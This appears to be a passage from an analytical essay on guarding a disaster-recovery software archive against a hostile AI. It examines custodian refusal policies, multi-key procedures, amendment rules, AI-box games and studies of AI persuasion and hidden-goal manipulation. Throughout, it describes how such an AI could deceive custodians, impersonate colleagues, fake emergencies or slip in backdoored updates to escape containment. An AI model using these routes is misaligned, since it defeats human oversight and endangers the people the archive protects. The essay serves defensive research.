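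This partly answers the objection that stubborn custodians stay stubborn only while they think they are right. A custodian with this policy can refuse even if she doubts that she is right about the archive, as long as she believes she is a bad judge of the AI's arguments. A brilliant argument from it only confirms that belief. She can admit that she has no reply and still keep the archive shut. The policy must also cover arguments against the policy itself, such as a faultless case for a single exception. The arithmetic can't show whether she could keep to the policy while feeling entirely convinced, because that is a question of psychology. This uncertainty is one reason for custodians to bind themselves in advance.

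The policy still allows her to accept what she can check completely without the speaker's help. The puzzles in Mercier's laboratory examples have short solutions, and anyone who follows one can check every step. In a long argument, she may miss a flaw because it is in a step she took on trust. No short solution of this kind would let her check whether a hostile AI has gone from the world's computers.

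Under this policy, she will also refuse sound arguments. If the engineers outside have a correct but very technical case that the AI is gone, she can't find a flaw in it or check it, so she will turn them away. This mistake is rare if only one request in a hundred is genuine, but if half are, she is wrong half the time, and each mistake could end in a missed recovery. Mercier thinks rejecting accurate information is already the more common error. He points out that people who refuse vaccines have generally heard the correct account and dismissed it.

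Because the AI can pose as other people, the custodian also has to refuse anyone it might be imitating, including colleagues who have noticed a real mistake in the rules for opening the archive.

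## The view that procedures, not people, must carry the weight

Security engineers assume that someone will eventually fool, bribe or break any given member of staff, so they would not rely on one custodian's ability to refuse, however good her reasons. They design the system so that compromising one person is not enough to open the archive. A bank that needs both its own key and the customer's to open a safe-deposit box follows the same principle, since a thief who tricks the clerk still has to trick the customer.

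The engineers agree with those who think no individual is safe from persuasion. But they deny that this dooms the archive, because an institution can require more for access than any one person is able to give away. They are betting that any attempt to persuade a custodian may fail, and that a failed attempt may be discovered. If an AI could persuade anyone with certainty, a rule requiring five custodians to agree would only mean that it had to persuade five people instead of one.

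### Planning for the person who fails

Employers have tried for years to train staff to resist deception, and the mixed results help explain the engineers' pessimism. *Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) describes a 15-month study of more than 14,000 employees that tested voluntary training delivered alongside simulated phishing emails. The training did not work, and in some cases it made people easier to fool. But *Breaking Bad Email Habits* (2026), which surveys earlier research, includes a 2017 experiment by Jensen and colleagues in which mindfulness training reduced susceptibility more than teaching people rules did. A good course might well help seven carefully chosen custodians, but the archive would still need a plan for when one of them was deceived.

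Network designers have reached a similar conclusion about trusting insiders. In *Zero Trust Architecture*, Rose sets out an approach for NIST in which no request is trusted just because it comes from inside an organisation's own network. An archive guard following the same approach would check the director's authority as carefully as a stranger's.

IANA's *DNSSEC Practice Statement for the Root Zone KSK Operator* (2020) requires at least seven people from four different roles to reach and use the internet's root signing key. IANA assumes that 5% of its trusted people are dishonest, and it chose the required combinations so that the chance of finding a group willing to collude is less than one in a million. Nobody may hold more than one role, and auditors may not help control the key. The example archive falls short of this standard because four of its seven key holders also command the guards,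 maintain the reading machines or sit on the board.

However, the 5% is an assumed rate of dishonesty. A hostile AI would mostly target honest people, and it might deceive far more than 5% of them, perhaps several at once with the same lie.

### Leaving the AI only uncertain routes

Vermeer and Heitzenrater, in *Can Humans Devise Practical Safeguards That Are Reliable*, apply this kind of engineering to a superintelligent attacker. They start from limits in physics, computation and information theory that no amount of intelligence can remove. In their main scenario, Alice and Bob exchange a message that an AI called AIvan wants to intercept. Each time Vermeer and Heitzenrater give AIvan a new power, from finding stored keys to inventing new physics, the defenders add another layer of protection. They move the keys offline, shield the equipment against stray signals and adopt stronger encryption.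 Finally, they encrypt the message with a one-time pad, a random key as long as the message. No computer can break this encryption if the users keep the key secret and never reuse it.

AIvan can still try to persuade the people who hold the key. Vermeer and Heitzenrater treat these people as a side channel, a way around the security protocol, but expect it to be unreliable. Persuasion may fail or give the attacker away, and defenders can make it harder by requiring several people to authorise an action. Vermeer and Heitzenrater offer this as a hypothesis that researchers still have to formalise and test, and they do not promise a perfect defence.

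*Hardening against AI takeover is difficult but we should try*, a forum post about their RAND report, objects that humans have already beaten many of the safeguards it recommends. The Stuxnet worm, for instance, got into machines that had no network connection. This objection is serious for an archive, because its reading machines might be infected before anyone installs them. The post is more favorable to the report's ideas about persuasion. It quotes the claim that a chain of several people can reliably reduce AIvan's prospects to a "vanishingly small chance of success", and replies that this would be exciting if true. Where the technical barriers hold, the AI has to turn to the custodians, and it then risks alerting them in a way that a silent technical attack would not.

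The longer an AI tries to persuade a custodian, the more it risks exposure, which limits its overall chance of success. The earlier figure of 97% over ten years, for a custodian with a 0.1% chance of giving in each day, applies only if the AI can keep trying whatever happens. Suppose that each day there is also a 1% chance that she recognises the approach and reports it, and that her colleagues then shut the AI out for good. Exposure is then ten times as likely as success, so the AI has at most a 1 in 11 chance, or about 9%, of succeeding before it is exposed, however many years it continues. In general, if its daily chance of success is s and its daily chance of exposure is d, its overall chance of success cannot exceed s/(s + d).

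This result overstates how well the custodians would do if the AI can come back under another name. A patient AI would also choose approaches with a very small d, as Jia Tan did by contributing two years of useful work to xz.

On the other hand, an exposed AI could lose more than its chance at the archive. If investigators traced a forged request back to an AI that was hiding until containment ended, people would know to keep everything switched off. Gruetzemacher thinks that uncertainty about success could deter an AI from attempting a takeover. He adds that a system expecting to be replaced soon might take large risks anyway, and an AI that people were already hunting would have even less to lose.

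Detection can also help after a successful attack. If the archive keeps earlier versions of its files, custodians who discover a corrupted file before the recovery can go back to a clean version. They would have much less time to act after a reconnection, because the AI might do its damage before anyone pulled out the cable.

### Whoever can change the rule

The main objection to relying on procedures is that people write them, interpret them and decide when to suspend them. An AI that cannot persuade five custodians to break a rule may find it easier to persuade two of them to change it.

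Suppose the example archive's board has three members, two of them custodians, and decides by majority. Those two could vote to reduce the number of keys required from five to two, then open the archive with their own keys, without breaking any rule. The archive would appear to be protected by five people, although two could open it.

The five-key requirement is an operating rule, which governs what people may do with the archive. The board can change operating rules by majority vote, and that voting requirement is an amendment rule. An attacker will target whichever rule is easier to satisfy, so if changing the rules takes fewer people than opening the archive, the amendment rule determines how safe the archive is. Changing the rules should arguably be harder than opening the archive, because a loosened rule stays in force, and the AI could wait to exploit it until the people who might have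 objected had retired.

The amendment rule also needs protection from amendment. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) distinguishes two ways of controlling who may change a permission. Under "hierarchical control", changing a permission requires a higher-level permission, and an attacker can work up the levels until he finds one that somebody has left weak. Under "self control", each permission specifies who may change it. An archive could use self control by requiring six of the seven custodians to act together to change the five-key rule or this requirement itself.

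Zero-trust networks have the same weak point in software. They depend on a "policy engine" to decide which requests to allow. SecurityWeek, reporting on NIST's guidance, notes that an attacker with the right credentials could subvert the engine, or a legitimate user could do so by accident.

Even a careful organisation like IANA leaves considerable room for judgement in its amendment rules. The committee that amends its practice statement has members from IANA's operator and from ICANN, the non-profit body that coordinates the internet's naming system. Under the 2020 edition, the committee gives public notice of important changes but not minor ones, and it alone decides which are minor. It can also make an important change immediately if it judges this necessary to stop or prevent a security breach. IANA separately requires a record of every change to its key management policy, which might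 at least help an auditor find a bad amendment later.

The same organisations can move slowly when they choose. ICANN gave the public two months to comment on its *Proposed Root KSK Algorithm Rollover* (2026), a plan to change the type of cryptography behind the root key, and some of the 12 submissions raised technical concerns. A hostile AI would avoid that slow process by reporting an urgent security breach to the committee.

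Emergencies can also loosen rules without any formal amendment. In 2020 the pandemic stopped IANA's key holders from travelling to a signing ceremony. Domain Incite, a news site covering the domain-name industry, reported that four of them had posted their keys in tamper-evident bags to different members of IANA's staff, who would stand in for them while they watched remotely. If the ceremony proved impossible, the last resort was to stop signing the root. The plan was sensible, but it gave employees four outsiders' keys, one more than routine use needs. The outsiders had to rely on a remote view, which a hostile AI might be able to fake.

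An archive could reduce this danger by letting a few people tighten the rules at once, while requiring the full procedure and a waiting period to loosen them. A frightened board could then lock the archive immediately but would have to wait to open it. The drawback is that the board would also have to wait in a genuine emergency.

The AI might have begun winning the board's trust long before any emergency. *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations* describes a hypothetical official who dismisses an AI adviser's concerns about an infrastructure bill. His state then has to spend $40 million on emergency repairs, the AI spends hours helping him limit the damage, and he learns to listen when it disagrees with him. Later it shows him a mixture of real and synthetic evidence for something false. A board member could easily come to trust an AI in this way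 while everyone still thought it harmless, and a waiting period would not remove that trust.

*Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* goes further and doubts that existing political institutions could withstand a superintelligence, since revolutions are common and dictators have often held power for life. Revolutions show that rules lose their force when enough people stop supporting them, but a revolution needs many people and is hard to hide. Persuading two members of a three-person board would be easier to hide, so the board's composition is a more pressing worry than the general fragility of institutions.

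### An archive that leaves nobody a choice

A more radical answer is to remove human discretion. The builders could store the contents on write-once media, seal them behind a lock that opens only on a fixed date, and add a mechanism that destroys them if anyone breaks in early. Persuading, bribing or threatening the custodians would then achieve nothing, because they could not do what the AI wanted. The AI would also have no amendment rule to attack. In practice some discretion would remain, because somebody has to guard the building and a drill can open almost any lock.

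Sealed media are the most useful part of this design. They prevent alteration, and the custodians can keep the software reasonably current by sealing a new set every year alongside the old ones. A deceived custodian might put a bad file into this year's set, but she could not alter last year's.

A fixed opening date has much more serious drawbacks. If the archive opened once every ten years, people struck by a disaster at a random moment would wait five years on average for clean software. The AI would also know the date, and the archive would open on schedule even if the AI was still active.

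Automatic destruction suits secrets better than archives. APNIC's *Signing the root in public* (2025) explains that the offline devices holding the root signing key can destroy it if they detect tampering. This makes sense for a signing key because the main danger is theft, and IANA keeps backups. Most of what a recovery archive holds could be public, and the danger is loss or corruption. An AI trying to destroy an archive protected this way would only have to get someone to trigger the mechanism.

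Designers might instead have the archive open automatically in response to instrument readings. Gruetzemacher favours automatic "circuit-breakers" for accidents but wants people to authorise each step against an adversary, which adapts to the responders' actions. An AI that learned what would trigger an automatic opening would know which readings to forge.

No automatic rule can recognise an emergency that its designers did not foresee. ICANN had planned to replace the root signing key in October 2017. According to BTW Media's *ICANN made the DNSSEC root key rollover a public test*, it postponed the change after new data suggested that many network operators might not be ready, and it went ahead a year later with few problems. A machine set to the original date would have replaced the key on schedule. Yet ICANN's evidence came from computers across the internet, and a hostile AI might have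 been able to fake it. Letting people correct a bad plan therefore also gives such an AI a chance to manipulate their decision.

### Where the three views part

The three views differ on several matters of fact, and evidence could bear on each of them:

1. How often does someone who has resolved to refuse, and who knows that an AI wants to be let out, give in anyway? Those who trust determination expect many people never to yield.
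2. How much more persuasive is AI than the most skilled humans, and how much of its advantage remains when the listener is suspicious and has a lot to lose?
3. Can custodians avoid everything an AI has written or spoken and still find out when the archive ought to open?
4. If they do avoid it, how easily can the AI reach them through honest colleagues and false records?
5. Do commitments that people make in advance still hold when those people sincerely want to escape them?
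6. If an argument or a lie works on one custodian, how much more likely is it to work on the others? The engineers' case depends heavily on the answer.
7. Do threats and bribes succeed with people who have resisted every argument?
8. How many genuine recoveries would be lost under rules strict enough to keep the AI out?

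## What the AI-box games show

Hardly anyone has directly tested how often people who have resolved to refuse a persuasive AI give in anyway. The main exceptions are players of the AI-box game, in which one person plays a confined AI and tries to persuade another, the gatekeeper, to release it. They exchange typed messages for at least two hours. The AI's player wins if the gatekeeper chooses to let the AI out before the game ends, and loses otherwise.

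Yudkowsky devised the game for people who said they couldn't imagine an AI persuading them to release it against their will. He told a mailing list in July 2002 that its purpose was to show them they were wrong.

### The record

Yudkowsky played the AI in the first two games, in March and July 2002. He promised one gatekeeper $10 and the other $20 if they kept him in, but both let him out. In *Shut up and do the impossible*, he describes three more games, in which the gatekeepers offered him thousands of dollars if he could persuade them to let him out. He won the first and lost the next two, then stopped playing because he didn't like the person he became when he started to lose.

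Tuxedage reports two AI-box games from 2013 in *I attempted the AI Box Experiment again! (And won—Twice!)*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where people often discuss AI risk. By the end of that year Tuxedage claimed three wins and three losses. This probably counts only games as the AI, since the separate announcements add up to four wins, one of them as the gatekeeper. According to LessWrong's *AI Boxing (Containment)*, Justin Corwin played the AI 26 times with no time limit and won many of the games, but not all.

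Datawitch (2024), in *I played the AI box game as the Gatekeeper — and lost*, describes starting a game certain of winning, then giving in after about four hours. The opponent was a housemate who had not seemed unusually persuasive to Datawitch before the game. They didn't play for money, because $20 would have meant nothing to a well-paid software engineer.

Yudkowsky calls the results "strictly anecdotal evidence". He won three of his five games, and even if his opponents had been a random sample of determined people, that record would be compatible with any true success rate from about 15% to about 95%.

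### Secret transcripts and missing games

The rules forbid players to reveal what they said unless both agree. Yudkowsky explained in 2002 that people who read a transcript would say it wouldn't have convinced them, and would more easily believe they were immune. One reader reacted this way after *How To Win The AI Box Experiment (Sometimes)* (pinkgothic, 2015) described a game, replying that if they were worried about an unfriendly AI, they would never do what the gatekeeper did. That reader may have been right, but a different approach could still have persuaded them.

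But secrecy also stops outsiders from finding out why a gatekeeper gave in. A gatekeeper who worries about AI might agree to report a loss so that other people would worry too. Yudkowsky says he bribed nobody and kept to the spirit of the game. His rules require the gatekeeper to announce the release, so he could not have faked a win alone. Someone who read the log of one of Tuxedage's wins confirmed that the players had followed the rules. A reader of Datawitch's post suggested that a trusted person read every log and report only whether a bribe or a wish to publicise AI risk explained the result.

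In *The AI Box Experiment*, a forum thread started by Byzantine Laser, a poster who knows some of the players vouches for their sincerity but thinks they might still be mistaken or biased. The poster also thinks someone should run the experiment properly and publish the results.

Selective reporting could distort the record even if every player is honest. *What The Lord of the Rings Teaches Us About AI Alignment*, a forum essay, puts the AI's success rate at about half. Suppose the AI's player wins only 5 games in 100. People write up all five because they are surprising, but only five of the 95 gatekeepers who held out write up theirs, because they have little to tell. Readers would then see ten reports, with the AI winning half. Something like this has probably happened, though nobody knows on what scale. At least two readers of Datawitch's post mentioned in passing that they had won as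 gatekeepers, and one of them raised the same worry about unreported wins. Tuxedage, who had good reason to boast, called victory for the AI "the exception rather than the norm".

The players are also an odd group. Yudkowsky's stated policy was to play only against people who wanted to confine advanced AI in a box and who said they couldn't imagine being persuaded. The *Lord of the Rings* essay argues that people who have thought a great deal about strange AI scenarios, and who are unusually willing to change their minds in response to an argument, are the wrong people to guard an AI that may be hostile and superintelligent, though those traits are useful elsewhere. It favors prison guards, spies or people with a simple morality that they don't often re-examine.

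Corwin's games offer a partial check on this, because he approached his opponents himself. One of Tuxedage's readers described what was probably Corwin's series, from what the reader called an "extremely fallible memory". The gatekeepers came from outside the LessWrong community, and all but one let the AI out. The exception was a fundamentalist Christian who thought artificial intelligence immoral and at some point refused to keep discussing it. If this is accurate, people who don't enjoy arguing about AI can lose as well, and the one who held out did so by ending the argument. But this is one stranger's recollection of another's account, so I would not put much weight on it.

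In the games, several people who were sure of themselves, and who were free to refuse for any reason or none, apparently said yes to another human. This is some evidence that firmly resolving to refuse isn't always enough, although we can't use the games to estimate how often determined people give in. A candidate's confidence is therefore a poor reason to appoint her as a custodian.

### Whether money protects a gatekeeper

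Yudkowsky won both of his games for small sums but only one of three later games for large sums. The gatekeeper he beat in that one was Carl Shulman, an AI risk researcher, who wrote in a forum comment that he had intended to be indifferent to the money because he was curious about Yudkowsky's methods. Shulman thought Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a real reason outside the game to win, whether money or status, and that beating him had made Yudkowsky overconfident about the next two games.

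This is plausible, but five games are far too few to establish it. If the stakes made no difference and chance alone decided which three of the five games Yudkowsky won, he would still have won both low-stakes games 3 times in 10. The evidence is stronger if Shulman's game also counts as low-stakes, since he says he didn't care about the money. Yudkowsky then won all three games against indifferent gatekeepers and neither of the two against motivated ones, which chance would produce only 1 time in 10. But Shulman gave this explanation after everyone knew the results.

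Some people have offered to test the idea. One reader of Datawitch's post was willing to play gatekeeper at ten-to-one odds, risking at least $10,000 against the persuader's $1,000, and predicted that nobody would accept. A persuader who could win half of such games would make $4,500 on average from the smallest bet. If good persuaders keep turning down offers like this, that suggests they don't expect to beat someone with a lot to lose.

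A custodian would have far more at stake than $10,000, but that may not help her resist. A gatekeeper with money on the game knows which answer will save it. The participants in the quiz experiments in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* also wanted to earn money, but a deceptive AI cost them some of it because they didn't know which answers were right. A custodian is in much the same position, since either opening the archive or keeping it closed could lead to deaths. Shulman acknowledged that a real keeper would have real reasons to release an AI as well as reasons not to.

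One forum reader thought a game without stakes was the most realistic, provided the gatekeeper could take the role seriously, because a bet gives the gatekeeper a reason to refuse even when he believes release would be best. An archive could create the same one-sided incentive by fining custodians for every release. Custodians would probably make fewer false releases, but they would also refuse more genuine requests.

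### The rules compared with an archive

Yudkowsky wrote out his full rules only after the second game. The first two players had agreed in advance only to secrecy and the two-hour minimum, though he says he voluntarily followed his side of the later rules in those games.

The table compares the main conditions of the game with those of guarding an archive. "Easier" means that the condition makes release easier to obtain in the game than from a well-run archive, so the games exaggerate the danger. "Harder" means the opposite.

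| Condition of the game | Situation at an archive | Release in the game is |
|---|---|---|
| The gatekeeper must keep talking for the agreed time | Custodians may end a conversation or never start it | Easier |
| The gatekeeper decides alone and may not consult real friends | Several custodians must agree, and they can confer | Easier |
| The gatekeeper may not set a tripwire that punishes the AI for arguing | Any attempt at persuasion can trigger an alarm and a lockdown | Easier |
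| If the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the players skip ahead a week | A waiting period takes real time | Easier |
| The AI's player makes up the result of any test the gatekeeper runs | Custodians run their own tests, perhaps on instruments the AI has corrupted | Somewhat easier |
| The AI's player may not offer real bribes or make real threats | A hostile AI may do both | Harder |
| Tricking the gatekeeper does not count as a win | Trickery may be all the AI needs | Harder |
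| The gatekeeper knows that the AI is speaking and that it wants to get out | The AI can pose as somebody else | Harder |
| Refusing costs the gatekeeper nothing, even if the AI was telling the truth | A wrong refusal can be a missed recovery | Harder |
| The game usually lasts a few hours | The AI may have years | Harder |
| A human plays the AI | The AI may be a better persuader than any human | Harder |

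The duty to keep talking probably helps the AI's player most. Yudkowsky's version is fairly lax, since a gatekeeper can answer every message with a single letter while reading something else. Tuxedage thought this went against the spirit of the experiment and banned one-letter replies and doing other things during the game. Tuxedage's games are therefore a better test of what argument can do to someone who listens, but a worse guide to custody, where nobody would oblige the custodians to give a hostile AI their full attention.

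The ban on tripwires matters because the AI's player loses only time if the first hour goes badly, whereas a real hostile AI would risk exposure each time it approached a custodian. Custodians could not destroy an AI that was already at large, but they could lock the archive and warn everyone else.

One of Tuxedage's games suggests that a real delay would help. Soon after the gatekeeper, SoundLogic, let the AI out, a reader asked whether SoundLogic still endorsed the decision. SoundLogic wasn't sure, and wanted to see how it felt in a week or so. Later, "after a fair bit of thought", SoundLogic said no, and described the earlier state of mind as more like a phase than a momentary lapse, one that lasted quite a while. If an archive had imposed a waiting period longer than that phase, and had kept the AI away from SoundLogic in the meantime, the release might never have happened. The game's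 rule about skipping ahead removes this protection, because a week can pass in a single sentence, after which the AI resumes talking.

Custodians would gain less from being able to run their own tests. Yudkowsky lets the AI's player invent the results of the gatekeeper's tests because a sufficiently advanced AI might alter its own code or disguise its thoughts. This rule is unfair to a gatekeeper who could have called in outside experts. But custodians checking whether a hostile AI was gone might be reading instruments that it controlled, and then the rule would be realistic.

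Of the rules that make the games understate the risk, the rule against trickery has the largest effect. Yudkowsky wanted to test whether an AI could make a gatekeeper want to release it, so he excluded every other way out. If the gatekeeper accepts a blueprint that a real AI could use to escape, or gives it a limited internet connection that it could exploit, the AI's player still hasn't won. By the same standard, an archivist who accepted Jia Tan's backdoored version of xz as a routine update would count as having resisted the AI. The games therefore provide almost no evidence about whether an AI could get an archive altered, because it would only need a custodian to believe that she was doing her job.

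The game also differs from custody because the gatekeeper can refuse without consequences. The rules allow him to be illogical or drop out of character, and Tuxedage thought a gatekeeper should win by default. A custodian can't refuse every request, because one may be genuine.

Nobody has measured these biases, so they can't be added together. The games probably understate custodians' ability to resist an AI that openly asks them to connect the archive to a network, if they can hang up, confer and wait. They overstate that ability when the AI pretends to be a colleague with a patch. Shulman drew a similarly limited conclusion about confining an AI. He thought the games provided a bit of evidence, but did not show that confinement was useless when it involved more than one person at a keyboard.

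### Trials with real language models

There is no known controlled version of the game in which a real language model tries to persuade human gatekeepers to release it. *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues, 2026) reports the closest experiment, in which 120 people from an online panel each made four decisions with an AI assistant's help. In two of those decisions, the assistant secretly pursued a goal of its own. In one scenario, a coding assistant helping to set up a website tried to get permission to read and change everything in the user's home folder. Across the four scenarios, when the assistant had a hidden goal, participants made the decision that served that goal 65.4% of the time.

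Some of those participants might have made the same choice without any pressure, and none of them had the job of refusing. They were closer to a technician dealing with a plausible request than to a gatekeeper who knows what the AI wants. Other participants received private warnings during the conversation from a second, weaker AI that was watching for manipulation, and for them the success rate fell to 30.4%. But the warnings also made participants 8.6 percentage points less likely to make the right decision when the assistant was honest.

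Custodians would have a general warning from their first day, which should help. But a general warning is less useful than a specific alert about the current conversation, and even with such alerts the assistants succeeded in three cases out of ten. The participants also had very little to lose, and the conversations were short, with about ten messages from each side.

Campedelli, Penzo and colleagues (2024), in *I Want to Break Free!*, had one language model play a prison guard with orders to keep control and another play a prisoner who wanted either an extra hour in the yard or to escape. Depending on the model, the guard granted the extra hour in 23% to 65% of conversations but allowed an escape in only 3% to 7%.

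The low escape rate is less reassuring than it looks, because many of the prisoners never tried to escape. With Llama 3, the model whose prisoners escaped least often, 91% of those who were supposed to escape never tried to persuade the guard. Taken at face value, the figures mean that the guard gave in to more than a third of those who did try. These models are old and weak by current standards, and a model playing a guard is not a person. But custodians should expect to meet the same difference between requests, because proposing a small update to an archive is more like asking for time in the yard than asking to be let out of prison.

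A better test would not be hard to design. In 2002 Yudkowsky listed several variants that he had no time to try. In one, a committee of gatekeepers must act together to release the AI, but the AI can talk secretly to any member, who may then tell the others the truth about the conversation or lie. In another, the AI also wins if it tricks the gatekeepers into accepting a harmful gift, and an outside judge decides whether it has done so. Both variants are much closer than the original game to the situation of an archive's guardians. Hal Finney, a member of the same mailing list, suggested questioning gatekeepers in public beforehand so that everyone could see how committed they were.

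Researchers could now use language models to play the AI in as many games as they liked. To show with 95% confidence that fewer than 1 in 100 gatekeepers of a given kind would release the AI, they would have to run about 300 games, each with a different gatekeeper, without a single release.

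## How persuasive AI has been measured to be

The AI-box games are few and mostly secret, but researchers have measured how well AI persuades thousands of other people, nearly all of whom had less reason to resist than a custodian would. Hackenburg and colleagues made the fullest comparison between AI and skilled humans, in four experiments covering 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. They registered their plans for each experiment before collecting any data.

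In the first three experiments, participants rated their agreement with one of ten statements about British policy on a scale from 0 to 100. They then exchanged typed messages, typically for 14 minutes, with a human or an AI that argued for the statement, and rated it again. Nobody told them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic, and the researchers counted only the change in agreement beyond that group's as persuasion.

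| Human persuaders | Experience and preparation | Points moved | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random members of an online panel | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Tournament winners | 87 of the best from 1,154 contestants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | Typically 10,000 career conversations, and a week with the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | Semi-finalists or better at major international competitions, with about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |
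| The same debaters after coaching | About eight more hours with the AI that had beaten them | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The humans in every group except the first competed for prizes of up to £1,000, and the debaters also chose the issues. The AI still moved people by 13 or 14 points, while the best-prepared humans moved them about 70% as far. Among participants who initially opposed the statement, 48% supported it after talking to the AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a human.

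### What slowing the AI down achieves

The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a 54-word reply, while the AI wrote 294 words in less than a second. In the second experiment, the researchers limited the AI to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, and its lead over the coached debaters fell to 0.0 points, plus or minus about 1.7. The number of factual claims the AI made per conversation also fell, from about 37 to 12. Across all the human and AI groups, those that made more claims persuaded people more.

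The restriction removed 4.2 of the AI's 14 points, so a custodian who imposed it would still face about 70% of the effect. The researchers limited speed and length together, so the result doesn't show which limit matters more for a custodian.

### From opinions to actions

In the fourth experiment, participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity Save the Children. The human persuaders were 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised more than £800,000 for the charity, though here they had to type. Compared with the control conversation, the canvassers raised the average gift by about 7p and the AI by about 21p.

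*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), a study of 14,779 people by some of the same researchers, reports that AI could get people to sign real petitions and give money. It found no correlation between the AI's effects on attitudes and its effects on behaviour. This makes it hard to use measured changes in people's policy opinions to estimate the chance that an AI could persuade somebody to unlock an archive.

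The paid quiz run by Schoenegger and colleagues tested whether AI could also persuade people against their own interests. Only the most accurate quiz takers received a £10 bonus. For each question, the researchers told the persuader whether to argue for the right or wrong answer, so each quiz taker with a partner got both honest and dishonest advice from the same source. The AI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, was more persuasive than paid humans for both right and wrong answers, even though the researchers had warned everyone that their partner might be an AI and might not be helpful.

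Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, gave 233 people imaginary dilemmas, each with one good option and three harmful ones. When the AI assistant had a hidden aim, people moved to a harmful option in about 60% of the financial dilemmas, compared with roughly a third when the assistant was neutral. In the emotional dilemmas, the figures were 42% and 13%. Giving the assistant established psychological tactics made little difference, so an AI apparently needs no special training in manipulation to have this effect. However, people may have been less careful than they would be with real money.

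*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (Salvi, Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, 2026) reports experiments in which 2,012 readers each chose an e-book they would actually receive, from a catalogue where one title in five was secretly sponsored. Of the readers who used an ordinary search page with the sponsored books near the top, 22.4% chose one, compared with 61.2% of those who used a chatbot instructed to promote them. Those readers don't seem to have lost much by choosing a sponsored book, because they were about as likely as anyone else to keep their book when the researchers offered them a dollar instead.

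Results like these may not transfer from one subject to another. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) tested one model on 10,101 people in Britain, America and India, and compared it with cards that gave equally one-sided information. The AI made people significantly more willing to commit money in the finance task, but not in the health or public policy tasks. Indian participants also responded differently from the others on most measures. Akbulut and colleagues conclude that researchers need to test manipulation in the setting that worries them, but nobody has tested it in an archive.

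### Advisers that keep being wrong

Custodians would deal with some of the same correspondents for years, so it matters whether people notice that an adviser keeps misleading them. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments on this question. Participants answered 30 questions about science, logic and probability, then discussed five of them with an adviser for up to five minutes each. The researchers controlled how often the adviser argued for the right answer in the first four conversations. In the fifth, the adviser always disagreed with the participant.

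The third experiment is the most relevant to custodians, because its fifth question was the one each participant had answered correctly with the most confidence. Average confidence was 95%, and the researchers estimated that fewer than 3% of participants would have switched by chance. The table shows the share whom the AI talked out of the right answer.

| AI's record in the first four conversations | Participants learned the correct answer each time | Participants never learned it |
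|---|---|---|
| Always right | 67% | 38% |
| Always wrong | 21% | 48% |

Without feedback, the AI's record made no significant difference to how often it persuaded participants, and an adviser that had been wrong four times running still persuaded about half of them. Feedback let participants learn whether an adviser was good or bad. Of those who learned that theirs was good, two thirds then gave up an answer they had been almost sure of.

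An archive's custodians would often be like the people without feedback, since they might not learn that an update was corrupt until the recovery. They could get some feedback by running drills in which supervisors know which requests are false, or by asking an adviser questions with known answers. These tests would expose an incompetent adviser, but a patient, hostile AI would pass them all, as Jia Tan's early patches to xz passed review, and passing would make it more persuasive.

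A good record helped human advisers much less than it helped the AI. In the fourth experiment, which used a newer model, the AI persuaded 90% of participants in the last conversation if it had always been right before, and 55% if it had been right half the time. For human advisers the figures were 51% and 45%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may expect past performance to predict future performance more reliably for a machine than for a person.

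Participants were also bad at judging why an adviser was wrong. In the first experiment, those who had just caught the AI in four errors out of four thought honest mistakes and deliberate deception were about equally likely. A custodian who made the same misjudgement might correct a correspondent when she should raise the alarm.

Participants who were right were harder to persuade when they were confident, but across the experiments the AI would still have persuaded an estimated 60% of those who were 90% confident. People who like thinking hard also resisted a little better, which might be worth considering when appointing custodians. Most of the participants were psychology students with nothing to lose, and they had no colleague to ask or rule to follow.

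### Labels, warnings and training

Telling people that they are talking to an AI does almost nothing to make it less persuasive. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) reports an experiment in which 1,500 British adults talked to a chatbot arguing for a policy. Their views shifted by 12.6 points when the chatbot had no label and by 13.1 points when a prominent label identified it as AI. Nearly everyone recognised it as an AI even without the label. When the label also quoted the chatbot's instructions, including the one to hide its purpose, the shift fell to 6.3 points.

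A vaguer warning can work about as well. *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion* (Orchinik and Rand, 2026) reports two experiments with 3,208 Americans. Some participants were told that people can instruct AI to persuade and that it may present facts selectively. Warnings cut the change in political opinions by 48%. Also telling participants which side the AI would take made no significant difference.

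These results are encouraging for custodians, who would know from their first day that a hostile AI would try to get into the archive. But the warning removed only half of the effect, and warnings don't always work that well. When Salvi and colleagues told readers that the chatbot would promote some books and labelled those books as sponsored, the share who chose a sponsored book fell only from 61.2% to 55.5%, which may have been due to chance. Perhaps people mind less about being steered towards a novel than towards a policy. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr add that a warning may become less effective as people get used to it, and a custodian might see the same one every working day for ten years.

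More specific warnings worked better in *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026), an experiment in which 488 people sought advice from an AI with a harmful hidden goal. For about half of them, the screen named and explained each manipulative tactic as the AI used it, and their beliefs moved 78% less towards the AI's goal. However, the researchers could label the tactics only because they had made the AI state its plan before each reply. When a second AI tried to identify the tactics from the text alone, it agreed with human judges hardly more often than chance, though the judges agreed only moderately with each other. A second AI did give useful warnings in the *LLM Wardens* experiment, so automatic detection may still be worth having, but custodians couldn't rely on it to catch a subtle opponent.

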